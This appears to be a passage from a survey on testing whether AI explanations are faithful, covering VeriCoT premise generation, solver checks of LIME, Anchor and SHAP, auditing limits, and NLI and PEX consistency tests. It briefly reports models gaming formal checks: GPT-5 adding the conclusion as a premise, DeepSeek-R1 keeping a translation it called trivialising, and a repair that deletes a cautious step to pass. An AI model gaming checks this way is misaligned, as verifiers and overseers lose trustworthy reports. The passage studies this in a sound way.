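People leave obvious premises out of their arguments, so a checker that never added any would reject almost every argument. Without its search for premises, VeriCoT accepted only 3.3% of the chains on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on the tax questions. Most of the chains that pass therefore depend on premises that a language model supplied after it was given the statement they had to prove.

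In the first step of the Charlie example, the added premise is identical to the step. This is harmless because the question contains the same statement. But any step follows from itself, so if the premise generator repeats an unsupported step, the step will pass the solver's check, and only the judge can prevent the chain from passing. The judge, itself a language model, rated between 87% and 96% of the premises attributed to the documents as supported by them. It rated 93.0% of common-sense premises as acceptable on BioASQ, 90.5% on ProofWriter and 83.9% on the tax questions.

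Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, found that GPT-5 sometimes added the conclusion as a premise. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems and had them write formulas and proofs for Lean, a program that checks proofs. In one version, the model first translated the problem and then had to write a proof without altering the translation. Over three runs of each problem, GPT-5 added premises at the second stage in 107 cases. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, an added premise stated the conclusion. This tended to happen after earlier proof attempts had failed.

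Comparing the two stages reveals such additions, but DeepSeek-R1 made its errors during the translation, where the comparison can't detect them. One problem described a victory at a place, and the conclusion was about a victory at an event held there. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the event. It wrote in its reasoning that this "would make the theorem trivial", but used the translation anyway. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, could not complete the proof, and added the conclusion as a premise, but then answered "uncertain".

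Kim and colleagues found little of this when the models translated and proved in a single pass. The models usually reported failure when they could not find a proof, even when the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. However, some inaccurate translations went undetected. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the language model judging the translations did not flag the error.

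Legal arguments are especially prone to invented premises because they depend so much on unstated background. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), a language model translating a premise from a legal text into formulas added rules that the premise did not contain, about permissions, duties to return material and clauses that survive the end of an agreement. Instructing models to state their assumptions did not solve the problem. When the models reasoned over the formulas themselves, they were more accurate than a strict solver, but partly because they relied on assumptions that the text did not support.

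### Arguments that resist formal logic

Many good arguments are not deductive. "Most applicants with three missed payments default, so this applicant will probably default" gives a reason for its conclusion, but the conclusion could be false even if the premise is true. A translator can report that such a step does not fit the logic it uses, or it can change "most" to "all", which makes the argument valid but its premise false.

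In one of Feng and colleagues' tax examples, a repair removed this kind of caution. The question was whether a section of the tax code applied to Alice, an American employer who had paid Bob for agricultural labour. In its chain of thought, the model wrote that there "might be jurisdictional implications" and that the text it had been given contained nothing about geographical limits. VeriCoT rejected this step as untranslatable because it expressed a possibility. The model then deleted the step, and the shorter chain passed.

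The accepted version also assumes that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labour. VeriCoT labels this premise as common sense, but it is a legal claim whose truth depends on the exceptions and conditions in the statute. A lawyer might well prefer the rejected version. An office that uses such a tool should therefore have a person read any step marked "untranslatable", rather than have the model revise the step to remove the label.

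Better translators would reduce some of these problems. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write solver programs, read the results and correct their own formulas. Their smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, improved from 85.6% to 97.0% accuracy across 37 benchmarks. VeriCoT's pass rates with a 2024 model may therefore be lower than what is possible now. Ganguly and colleagues still evaluate program quality separately, because a program can run successfully but misrepresent the problem.

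### Valid arguments that the model did not use

Even if the translation is perfect and the premises are true, passing the check doesn't show that the model used the argument to reach its answer. If the bank's written policy set a minimum income of 30,000, VeriCoT could accept an explanation of the refusal that cited this policy, even though the model ignores income and decides by postcode.

VeriCoT's repairs illustrate the same gap. In all three examples that Feng and colleagues publish in full, the model's original answer was correct and stayed the same while the argument for it changed. The model wrote the accepted argument after it had already answered, so that argument cannot have produced the original answer. The repaired argument may be a better justification, but an auditor who wants to know why the model answered as it did should keep the original argument.

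Checking steps during reasoning only partly solves this problem. *LogicTrack* (2026) has a solver test each step as the model reasons, makes verified conclusions available to later steps, and logs the results. The accepted steps can then influence the answer, but something else in the prompt, such as a planted hint, may already have determined it.

Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) point out in *NSF-CoT* that many tests of faithfulness don't check whether the written steps support the answer. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) look for signs of faulty reasoning in the model's internal computation instead of its text. They corrected some of the model's errors by changing individual internal features that these signs pointed to, which is evidence that the features affected the reasoning.

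A solver could help determine whether income mattered to the bank's model, but it would need formulas that describe the model's own calculations, not sentences about them. VeriCoT also does not compare an explanation with the model's other answers, so it would not detect an inconsistency if the model had approved an applicant from another postcode who earned 20,000.

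## Proving whether a feature explanation holds for the model

For decision trees and similar models, a program can convert the model's calculations exactly into formulas, without needing a language model to translate them. A solver can then prove that the feature values in an explanation guarantee the model's output, or find an input with the same values that gets a different output. Explanations from popular methods often fail this test, but some of the counterexamples could never occur in practice.

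### Feature values that force the output

An abductive explanation is a set of feature values that forces the same output whatever values the other features take, and that loses this guarantee if any value is removed. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, defines the guarantee as follows, where *v* is the input being explained, *κ* is the model, *c* is its output for *v*, and *X* is the set of features in the explanation:

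for every possible input *x*: if *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for all *i* in *X*, then *κ*(*x*) = *c*

The sufficiency score described earlier tries one altered input, while this condition covers all of them. To test it, the solver looks for a counterexample:

*x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for all *i* in *X*, and *κ*(*x*) ≠ *c*

Suppose a bank uses a small decision tree. The tree first tests whether the applicant has missed a payment (*M*). If so, it refuses unless there is a guarantor (*G*). If not, it refuses only if the applicant has a large debt (*D*). As a formula:

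refuse ↔ (*M* and not *G*) or (not *M* and *D*)

The tree refuses an applicant who has a missed payment, a large debt and no guarantor. The solver gives these results for four possible explanations:

| Explanation | Result |
|---|---|
| Missed payment | Fails: the tree approves an applicant with a missed payment, a large debt and a guarantor |
| Missed payment, no guarantor | Holds |
| Large debt, no guarantor | Holds |
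| Missed payment, large debt, no guarantor | Holds, but is longer than necessary |

A program can find an abductive explanation by starting with all the feature values and trying to remove each in turn, restoring it if the proof then fails. This takes one solver query per feature. The result depends on the order. For example, removing the debt first leaves the missed payment and the lack of a guarantor, but if the program removes the missed payment first, the debt remains in its place. Finding the explanation with the fewest feature values is much harder.

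The third explanation in the table is valid because both branches of the tree lead to refusal for an applicant with a large debt and no guarantor. For this applicant, however, the tree never tested the debt. The proof shows only that the listed values are enough for a refusal, so a refusal notice based on it could cite a factor that the model did not use.

An explanation that lists every feature a decision tree tested can include unnecessary features. Marques-Silva gives an example in which a tree tests five features to reach its output, although two of them are enough to guarantee that output.

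### How often LIME and Anchor explanations hold

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) uses a solver to check explanations of boosted trees. A boosted-tree model adds up the scores from many small decision trees for each class and outputs the class with the highest total. The formulas given to the solver encode the score each path through a tree contributes, how the scores add up, and which total is the largest.

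The explanations came from LIME and Anchor. Anchor looks for a short list of feature values that usually keeps the model's output the same, and samples inputs to estimate how often the list does so. In one example, a simple model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor's explanation was that the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. But a toad has none of these either, and the model classified it as an amphibian. The repaired explanation was that the animal has a backbone and a tail but no feathers, milk, fins or legs.

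Ignatiev and colleagues sorted the explanations into three categories:

- **Optimistic:** some possible input has all the listed values but gets a different output.
- **Pessimistic:** the values force the output, but at least one of them is unnecessary.
- **Realistic:** the values force the output, and none is unnecessary.

Their models had 50 trees per class. The table shows the percentage of explanations in each category, with LIME first and Anchor second:

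| Dataset and prediction | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income over $50,000 | 61.3 / 80.5 | 7.9 / 1.6 | 30.8 / 17.9 |
| Lending: loan turns out bad | 24.0 / 3.0 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 75.6 / 97.0 |
| Recidivism: released prisoner reoffends | 94.1 / 99.4 | 4.6 / 0.4 | 1.3 / 0.2 |
| Compas: defendant reoffends | 71.9 / 84.4 | 20.6 / 1.7 | 7.5 / 13.9 |
| German: bad credit risk | 85.3 / 99.7 | 14.6 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.1 |

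Most of the failures seem to come from explanations that are too short. On the German credit data, Anchor's explanations averaged 2.2 features, while the corrected versions averaged 9.0. On the lending data, where Anchor did well, the averages were 1.3 and 1.4. LIME had lower failure rates on the other four datasets, perhaps partly because the researchers told it how many features to name, based on the size of a valid explanation.

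The check was fast enough for screening. It took 0.05 to 0.17 seconds per explanation on four datasets and 1.33 seconds on the German data. Correcting an explanation took less than half a second on those four datasets and about 8 seconds on the German data.

SHAP is harder to check because its values do not imply that any particular set of features is enough to determine the output. Marques-Silva instead compares exact Shapley values, which SHAP approximates, with abductive explanations. In one example, a small model outputs 1 only if feature 4 is on and exactly two of features 1, 2 and 3 are on. When all four are on, the output is 0, and it stays 0 if only feature 4 changes. Feature 4 appears in no abductive explanation for this output, yet its Shapley value of 0.17 is larger in magnitude than the −0.12 given to each of the other three features.

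Marques-Silva concludes that Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter. But Shapley values measure something different, because they average a feature's effect over many inputs, and feature 4 does affect the output when exactly two of the others are on. The example is a good reason not to treat the feature with the largest Shapley value as the reason for a particular output.

### Excluding impossible inputs

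A solver that considers every combination of values will also consider a husband who has never married. If only such a person refutes an explanation, the failure says little about how the explanation works for real people. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, therefore gave the solver rules about which combinations can occur, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". With *φ* standing for all the rules together, the condition becomes:

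for every possible input *x*: if *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for all *i* in *X*, and *x* satisfies *φ*, then *κ*(*x*) = *c*

A program extracted the rules automatically by looking for patterns with no exceptions in the training data. The researchers tested the effect on 62 versions of 24 public datasets and three kinds of model: decision lists, which are ordered sets of if–then rules; boosted trees; and neural networks simplified to use binary values. The table shows the average percentage of explanations that were correct without the rules and with them:

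| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarised neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.1 → 31.1 | 38.3 → 60.6 | 8.2 → 47.9 |
| SHAP | 49.5 → 91.7 | 72.9 → 93.8 | 58.9 → 95.0 |
| Anchor | 24.0 → 73.9 | 13.9 → 73.0 | 6.6 → 70.1 |

Many of the original failures therefore depended on combinations that never occurred in the training data. But on average, more than a quarter of Anchor's explanations and a larger share of LIME's still failed. SHAP's high scores are partly due to the length of its explanations, because Yu and colleagues included every feature that SHAP rated as favouring the output. Most of the correct explanations from all three methods were much longer than necessary.

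The rules also shortened the abductive explanations. For boosted trees on the Adult data, the smallest explanation averaged 2.8 features, down from 5.0.

These results depend on how accurate the rules are. On new data, the rules were more than 99% accurate on average, but each dataset yielded about 2,000 of them. If each rule wrongly excludes 1% of new cases, a case breaks 20 rules on average, although a few unusual cases may account for most of the violations. An explanation may fail for those unusual cases, and the solver would leave them out.

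A worse danger could arise with the bank that refuses applicants by postcode. If everyone with a low income in its data happened to live in a refused postcode, the program would extract the rule "if the income is low, the postcode is a refused one". The solver would then prove that a low income forces a refusal, although the model ignores income. Without the rule, the solver would find a counterexample, a person with a low income from an approved postcode. Yu and colleagues' method can list the rules an explanation relied on, so a person can reject any that describe a coincidence.

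### Most inputs or all inputs

Another reply to the 2019 results is that anchors were never guaranteed to hold for all inputs. Anchor's formal target is precision, the probability that a random input with the listed feature values gets the same output. Marques-Silva points out that the method's creators also describe an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". A counterexample refutes an anchor by that description, but it may just be one of the exceptions allowed under the precision target.

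Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures that count how common the exceptions are. For an input *x* and a model *f*:

consistency = probability that *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*), for a random *x*′ that **receives** the same explanation as *x*

sufficiency = probability that *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*), for a random *x*′ to which the explanation of *x* **applies**

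Consistency here means agreement between the model's outputs for inputs with the same explanation, and sufficiency is the same as Anchor's precision. Both use random inputs from the data on which people will use the model, such as data on a bank's applicants.

A false explanation can have perfect consistency. Suppose 100 applicants have incomes under 30,000, and 60 of them live in postcodes that the bank refuses. The bank gives those 60 the explanation "income under 30,000". Its consistency is 1, because everyone who receives it was refused. But its sufficiency is only 0.6, because it applies to all 100 applicants and the bank approved the other 40.

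SHAP attributions always add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two inputs with identical attributions must have the same output. This gives SHAP perfect consistency by construction, but it doesn't show that the individual attributions are right.

An explanation can have high sufficiency and still have counterexamples, as one record from the Adult data shows. For a married farm worker whom the model placed in the lower income group, Dasgupta and colleagues ran Anchor with a required precision of 0.5 and again with 0.95. The first explanation applied to 7,438 test records, of which 7,049 had the same prediction, a sufficiency of 0.95. The second, stricter explanation applied to 1,690 records, of which 1,655 had the same prediction, a sufficiency of 0.98. Both are optimistic by Ignatiev and colleagues' definition, because 389 records of real people contradict the first and 35 contradict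 the second.

The scores depend on the data, so they can change when the population changes. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult data into two groups with different shares of high earners, Anchor had the highest consistency in one group (0.934) and SHAP had the highest in the other (0.885). A bank that starts lending in a new region would therefore have to measure the scores again.

The scores can also be impossible to estimate. Estimation requires other inputs that share an explanation or to which it applies, so the amount of data needed grows with the number of different explanations. For a tree with 2,048 leaves that served as its own explanation, both true scores were 1, but the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 samples. If no explanation repeats, no amount of data is enough. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two explanation methods can give identical explanations on every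 finite sample even though one has true scores of 1 and the other 0.5.

An explanation should be proven for all possible inputs when it serves as a guarantee, for instance in a safety-critical system, or when someone might search for exceptions to exploit. An average is a poor substitute in these cases because, if the explanation fails for 2% of inputs, those inputs could all involve one small group of people. For understanding how a model generally treats its usual inputs, it is more useful to know how often the explanation fails than whether it ever does.

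Models built for fairwashing decide real cases by a protected attribute but artificial cases by a harmless feature, so their explanations need to be checked only on realistic inputs. A solver that considered all inputs would find real cases that contradict the false explanation, which names the harmless feature, but it would also reject the true explanation because of the artificial cases. For a bank's refusal notices, a solver with carefully reviewed rules about which applicants can exist seems the best compromise, because each counterexample is then someone who might actually apply.

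### Neural networks and the cost of proof

Solvers can explain boosted trees quickly, but neural networks are much harder. Checking one explanation of a neural network is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case, and finding a minimal explanation of an image may take one check per pixel. Researchers therefore usually prove a weaker guarantee, that the prediction stays the same under small changes in the brightness of the pixels outside the explanation. This doesn't cover replacing those pixels with a different picture.

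Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, reduce the cost by first checking a smaller network:

1. A program merges neurons that behave alike and calculates how much error this could cause. The smaller network outputs a range for each class that is certain to contain the original network's score.
2. If the range for the predicted class stays above all the others when the pixels outside the explanation vary, the explanation also holds for the original network.
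3. If not, the program takes a counterexample from the smaller network and tries it on the original.
4. If the original network also changes its output, the explanation fails. Otherwise, the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

The final explanation has the same guarantee as one computed on the full network. The table shows the average time per image, along with the share of Anchor's explanations that passed the same check:

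| Images | Full network | With merging | Anchor explanations that hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 208 seconds | 122 seconds | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 31 minutes | 20 minutes | 3% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 6.5 hours | 2.8 hours | 17% |

Anchor took about a second or less per image. A developer could wait nearly three hours for a proof about one important case, but could not screen thousands of explanations this way.

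*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method that does not guarantee a minimal explanation. The method calculates bounds on how much each pixel could affect the output and uses them to discard many pixels at once. It cannot discard pixels by checking each one separately, because two pixels that are irrelevant alone may change the output together. For one traffic-sign network, it took 7.4 seconds and kept 322 pixels on average, compared with 185 seconds and 338 pixels for VERIX+, the leading earlier method. The remaining pixels still provably determine the output within the permitted changes, but some of them may be unnecessary.

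Boumazouza and colleagues also report the first formal explanations for ResNet-2B, a deeper network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs and that exact methods are too slow to explain. A month later, *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) still tested its method on handwritten digits and traffic signs. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verification tools are still limited for state-of-the-art models, so these proofs cannot yet be used to check explanations of large language models.

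### Auditing explanations without the model

A solver needs the model itself, which a company may refuse to share. An outside auditor might instead collect many decisions with their explanations and check whether they are consistent. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that this can require an impractical amount of data.

In one auditing setup, an explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. An anchor, for example, defines a region in which the output should stay the same. The auditor cannot choose the inputs, but receives a random sample of them with the model's outputs and explanations, and has to estimate how often a rule's error within its region exceeds a chosen amount.

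The difficulty of auditing explanations depends on the locality *λ*, the smallest share of the data that any explanation's region covers. To test an explanation, the auditor needs other inputs from the same region, and these are rare if the region is small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that in the worst case the auditor needs a sample roughly proportional to 1/*λ*, and that a sample of about that size is enough. If some explanations covered only one applicant in a million, the auditor could need millions of decisions.

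The region where an explanation holds can become tiny when the input has many features. In an artificial example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in *d* dimensions, and the model gives the middle sphere one label and the other two the opposite label. An explanation for a point on the outer sphere uses a straight boundary within a ball around that point. Any such explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of all the data. With 21 features, that is about one input in 3.5 billion.

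Explanations may be much easier to audit on real data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think anchors for tables with few features can be audited. The two explanations of the farm worker's record each applied to more than a thousand other people. But the stricter one covered fewer than a quarter as many records as the looser one, so making an explanation more accurate can make it harder to audit. The results do not cover SHAP, whose explanations have no defined region.

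Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users who pool their decisions cannot guarantee that explanations of complex models are trustworthy, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. With full access to a boosted-tree model, the auditor could check each explanation with one solver query instead of a huge sample. The auditor would also have to confirm that the bank had supplied the model it actually uses, for example by running past applications through the supplied model and comparing the outputs with the bank's decisions.

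## Comparing what an explanation implies with what the model answers

An explanation often implies how a model would answer new questions. If the explanation is that the bank's model "refuses all incomes under 30,000", the model must also refuse someone who earns 25,000 and lives in an approved postcode. A program can submit that application, and an approval would prove the explanation false. A fixed rule derives the expected answer from the explanation, whereas simulatability tests rely on an observer to predict it. This kind of check also works on models that are too large for a solver, because no one has to convert the model's calculations into formulas. But the rule can derive the wrong answer, and a model's answers can agree with an explanation whose stated reasons played no part in producing them.

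### Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise

The most explicit check of this kind applies to natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The model receives a premise and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels. If the premise is "Two musicians are playing in a park", the hypothesis "Some people are outdoors" follows from it (entailment), "The park is empty" conflicts with it (contradiction), and "The musicians are sisters" may or may not be true (neutral). The e-SNLI collection includes explanations people wrote for such labels. In one variant, a photograph replaces the written premise.

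Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2023), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, use the explanation to write a new hypothesis. Their test, Faithfulness-through-Counterfactuals (FTC), works as follows:

1. The model labels a hypothesis, and an explanation accompanies the label.
2. A program extracts the two things that the explanation compares, *A* and *B*.
3. The program rewrites the hypothesis by replacing one with the other.
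4. The model labels the new hypothesis, and the program compares this label with the one that the explanation implies.

In one example, a photograph shows people playing woodwind instruments, and the hypothesis is that they are playing the piano. The correct label is contradiction, and the explanation says they are playing "other woodwind instruments", not the piano. The program changes the hypothesis to "There are people playing woodwind instruments", which the model should now label as entailment. If the model still answers "contradiction", the explanation counts as unfaithful.

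The expected label depends on the original one:

| Original label | What the explanation states | New hypothesis | Expected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | *A* is the same as *B*: "Protective gear is a piece of safety equipment" | A man in protective gear (originally "safety equipment") is working on metal | Entailment |
| Contradiction | *A* is not *B*: the people are playing woodwinds, not the piano | People are playing woodwind instruments | Entailment |
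| Neutral | *A* does not imply *B*: children on a sidewalk are not necessarily going home | With *A*: two kids are walking down a sidewalk | Entailment |
| Neutral | The same | With *B*: two kids are going home from school | Neutral |

The score is 1 minus the distance *d* between the model's probabilities for the new hypothesis and the expected label:

FTC = 1 − *d*(model's probabilities, expected label)

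Sia and colleagues tried three distances. Suppose the expected label is entailment, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to entailment, 0.3 to neutral and 0.1 to contradiction. The simplest version depends only on whether the expected label is the most likely one, so the score is 1. The Wasserstein version counts the probability of the opposite label in full and the probability of neutral at a lower rate, here 0.7, so the score is 1 − (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1) = 0.69. The version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives a score of 1 + ln 0.6, or about 0.49, and its scores have no lower limit.

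In many simulatability tests, an observer can often guess the label from the explanation's wording alone, because explanations of contradictions tend to have the form "A is not B". FTC avoids this problem because the model sees only the new hypothesis, not the explanation.

### Gaps in the derivation

The rule for entailment relies on the standard axiom that replacing a term with an equivalent one cannot change whether a sentence is true. But explanations often state something weaker than equivalence. "A dog is an animal" means that every dog is an animal, not that every animal is a dog. Sia and colleagues use this explanation to turn "The dog is barking at the girl" into "The animal is barking at the girl", which is valid because the new sentence is only less specific. But the same replacement is invalid in "no dog barks". If the dogs in a photograph are silent while a seal barks, "no dog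 barks" is true but "no animal barks" is false, and a model that judged both sentences correctly would fail the test.

The protective-gear example replaces a general term with a more specific one. A fire extinguisher is safety equipment but not protective gear, so the new hypothesis does not follow from the old hypothesis and the explanation. The new hypothesis is true only if the photograph shows protective gear. Natural logic, an older approach, tracks which positions in a sentence allow a more general term and which allow a more specific one. It could prevent both errors, but Sia and colleagues point out that it needs a database of how terms are related.

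The rule for contradiction has a larger gap. People who are not playing the piano are not necessarily playing woodwinds, since they might be playing violins. Sia and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that the explanation is sufficient for the model's label, so that exchanging the terms turns contradiction into entailment. But the rule needs an even stronger assumption, that the hypothesis is wrong only in the detail the explanation names. One wrong detail is enough to make a hypothesis false, so if there are others, the corrected hypothesis may still be false.

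The appendix to the earlier version, *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022), gives an example of this. The hypothesis was that a dog is sitting on a porch, and the explanation was that a dog cannot run and sit at the same time. The new hypothesis, "A dog is running on a porch", was still a contradiction, presumably because the dog was running somewhere else. Sia and colleagues attribute such cases to low-quality explanations, but this explanation gives a good reason for the original label.

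For neutral labels, the expected answers are reasonable, but the proof is not. Sia and colleagues rewrite "*A* does not imply *B*" as "*A* and not *B*", as classical logic allows. This would mean that the children on the sidewalk are *not* going home, so the expected label for *B* would be contradiction. To get "neutral" instead, they switch to a logic in which some statements are neither true nor false. The explanation actually means that the photograph does not settle whether *B* is true. The test with *B* also hardly involves the explanation. "Two kids are going home from school" almost repeats the original hypothesis, "Two kids walk home from school", so the test mostly measures whether the model gives a paraphrase the same label.

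When people labelled the new hypotheses, they disagreed with the derived labels in 46.6% of cases for contradiction, 13.3% for entailment, and 24.4% and 28.6% for the two neutral tests. A model that agreed with people would therefore often fail the contradiction test.

### Three experiments on FTC

Sia and colleagues tested FTC on an image classifier built on CLIP, with explanations from a separate model based on GPT-2. They first measured how well a program can rewrite hypotheses. Simple substitution can produce nonsense, such as "the boy is a tire swing" from "the boy is outside" and "A tire swing is usually installed outside". They therefore used the language model GPT-Neo to extract the terms and write the new hypothesis, after showing it 20 examples for each label. On 300 test cases, its hypotheses scored between 0.71 and 0.88 when compared with human-written ones using METEOR, a measure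 of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. However, a hypothesis that wrongly kept "the piano" could also score high, because it would share most of its words with the correct one.

The second experiment tested whether FTC scores are higher when the model and people agree about a new hypothesis than when they disagree. The result is the probability that a random case of agreement scores higher than a random case of disagreement, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. FTC ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, depending on the label and the distance. A measure based on simulatability ranged from 0.41 to 0.59, and one that tests whether noise affects the label and the explanation similarly ranged from 0.40 to 0.65.

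But these figures leave out all cases in which most people disagreed with the derived label. With those cases included, FTC's results for contradictions fall to between 0.44 and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The filtered comparison is also nearly circular. In the remaining cases, the derived label matches people's, so the model agrees with people if it gives that label to a hypothesis written by a person. FTC measures whether the model gives the same label to a program's rewrite of that hypothesis. The experiment therefore tests the quality of the rewriting more than it tests faithfulness. Sia and colleagues expected FTC to do well here because the two procedures are so similar.

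In the third experiment, they created bad explanations by giving the explanation model only part of its usual input:

| What the explanation model received | FTC | Simulatability measure |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, hypothesis and label | 0.126 | 0.047 |
| Hypothesis only | −0.200 | −0.035 |
| Photograph only | −0.055 | −0.063 |
| Label only | −0.245 | 0.068 |

Explanations based on the full input scored highest on FTC, while those based on the label alone scored highest on the simulatability measure. This is a useful sanity check, but the bad explanations were probably also less accurate about the photographs. If an explanation mentions a guitar that isn't there, a good classifier will reject the new hypothesis about a guitar, and FTC will fall regardless of the classifier's original reasons.

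In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank object that the method works only for NLI, where explanations follow a few templates, and that one model makes the prediction while another explains it. The explanation model receives CLIP's label but no information about how CLIP reached it.

### Searching for contradictory explanations

Some of FTC's templates come from an earlier paper, *Make Up Your Mind!* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019), which looked for pairs of inputs that lead a model to give contradictory explanations. It studied an NLI model that wrote an explanation, then predicted its label from the explanation alone.

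One test used a second model, trained to work backwards from a premise and an explanation to a hypothesis that might produce that explanation. For each explanation by the original model, a program wrote contradictory versions by deleting "not" or changing the template, so that "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep". The backward model proposed a hypothesis for each version, and the original model labelled and explained the new hypothesis. The program recorded a contradiction only if the new explanation matched one of the prepared versions word for word.

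Given a premise about a man snowboarding in midair, the model explained its label for the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow" with "Snowboarding is done outside". It explained its label for "The guy is outside" with "Snowboarding is not done outside".

From 9,824 test cases, the search found 1,044 contradictory pairs, of which 540 were distinct. In a manual check of 100 distinct pairs, 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic, which suggests about 443 usable pairs, or 4.51% of the number of test cases. Camburu and colleagues had also looked for contradictions by hand in three experiments and found none. The automatic search probably undercounts contradictions, because it missed any that were worded differently.

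*KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) made the search faster by replacing the templates with general rules, such as swapping an adjective for its opposite. For the model WT5-base, the search took 40 minutes instead of 10 days and found contradictions for 12.88% of test cases instead of 2.19%. Models with more convincing explanations were not always more consistent. On common-sense questions, people rated WT5-base's explanations higher than those of another model, CAGE (0.55 against 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the search found contradictions for 0.95% of test cases with WT5-base and 0.42% with CAGE.

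Jang and colleagues then added related facts from a public database to the models' inputs, such as "a dirt bike is a motorcycle". This removed 58% of the detected contradictions, but about 20% of the cases where the search found a contradiction afterwards were new.

A model can also learn to apply a false explanation consistently. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (2024) trains a model on related questions whose answers agree with an initial explanation. If the model's explanation is that sparrows can fly because all birds can, it is trained to answer that penguins can fly too. This raised the consistency of LLaMA 2 13B's explanations by 10.0% on the kinds of questions used in training and by 4.5% on others. Such training may make a model's answers more predictable, but in this example it removes an inconsistency that would have been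 a useful sign that the rule was false.

### PEX: how far an explanation supports the answer

Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, introduced a measure that does not require extracting logical relations from the text. They had language models judge whether online reviews were truthful or deceptive. In their opening example, GPT-4 cites a review's positive language as a reason for calling it truthful, but cites the same language as a reason for calling it deceptive when given the opposite verdict. Because this reason is used to support both answers, it does not explain why the model chose one over the other.

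Their measure, PEX (prediction–explanation consistency), uses a statistical quantity called the weight of evidence. As *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) explains, this is the amount by which evidence should change the logarithm of a hypothesis's odds. A positive value means that the evidence supports the hypothesis. For a question *q*, an answer *a* and an explanation *e*:

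PEX = log [ *p*(*e* | *q*, *a*) / *p*(*e* | *q*, not *a*) ]

This compares how likely the model is to write the explanation for its own answer with how likely it is to write it for the opposite answer. Because the probability of a long text is hard to estimate and depends on its length, Zhao and Daumé used another version in their experiments:

adjusted PEX = log [ *p*(*a* | *q*, *e*) / *p*(not *a* | *q*, *e*) ] − log [ *p*(*a* | *q*) / *p*(not *a* | *q*) ]

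By Bayes' rule the two are equal, but a language model's probabilities need not obey that rule, so they can differ in practice.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 80% that a review is deceptive, or odds of 4 to 1. If giving the model its own explanation raises this to 90%, or 9 to 1, the adjusted PEX is ln 9 − ln 4 = 0.81. If the probability instead falls to 60%, or 1.5 to 1, the score is −0.98. In this second case, the model still classifies the review as deceptive, but with a lower probability than before.

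Most explanations had negative scores (85.6% for Mistral 7B, 75.4% for Llama 2 13B and 61.7% for Yi-1.5 9B). Zhao and Daumé follow the convention of counting only scores above 2 as consistent, so some of the remaining explanations failed too. The scores also depended on how the researchers worded the prompt. The confidence intervals for the correlations between rankings from different wordings ranged from 0.21–0.33 to 0.52–0.60. Zhao and Daumé consider this relatively robust, but a score that varies this much with wording is a weak basis for rejecting an individual explanation.

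### Training for consistency

Zhao and Daumé then trained the models to write explanations with higher PEX scores. They sampled 80 explanations for each review and trained the models to prefer some of the highest-scoring ones to some of the lowest-scoring. Consistency improved by 1.8 to 6.6 points on the PEX scale, or by 43.1% to 292.3%, though percentages are hard to interpret on a scale that includes negative numbers. Mistral's average score on hotel reviews was still below zero after training, so its explanations still tended to count against its answers.

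To test whether the explanations had also become more faithful, the researchers used a form of simulatability as a proxy. A student model learned to imitate the original model from 10 or 20 of its answers, with or without explanations. The table shows the students' F1 scores on new reviews, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Reviews and model | Answers only | With ordinary explanations | With explanations after PEX training | Gain from PEX training |
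|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Mistral | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 | 3.6 |
| Hotels, Llama 2 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 | 5.1 |
| Hotels, Yi-1.5 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 | 4.9 |
| Amazon, Mistral | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 | 1.5 |
| Amazon, Llama 2 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 | 2.4 |
| Amazon, Yi-1.5 | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 | 9.7 |

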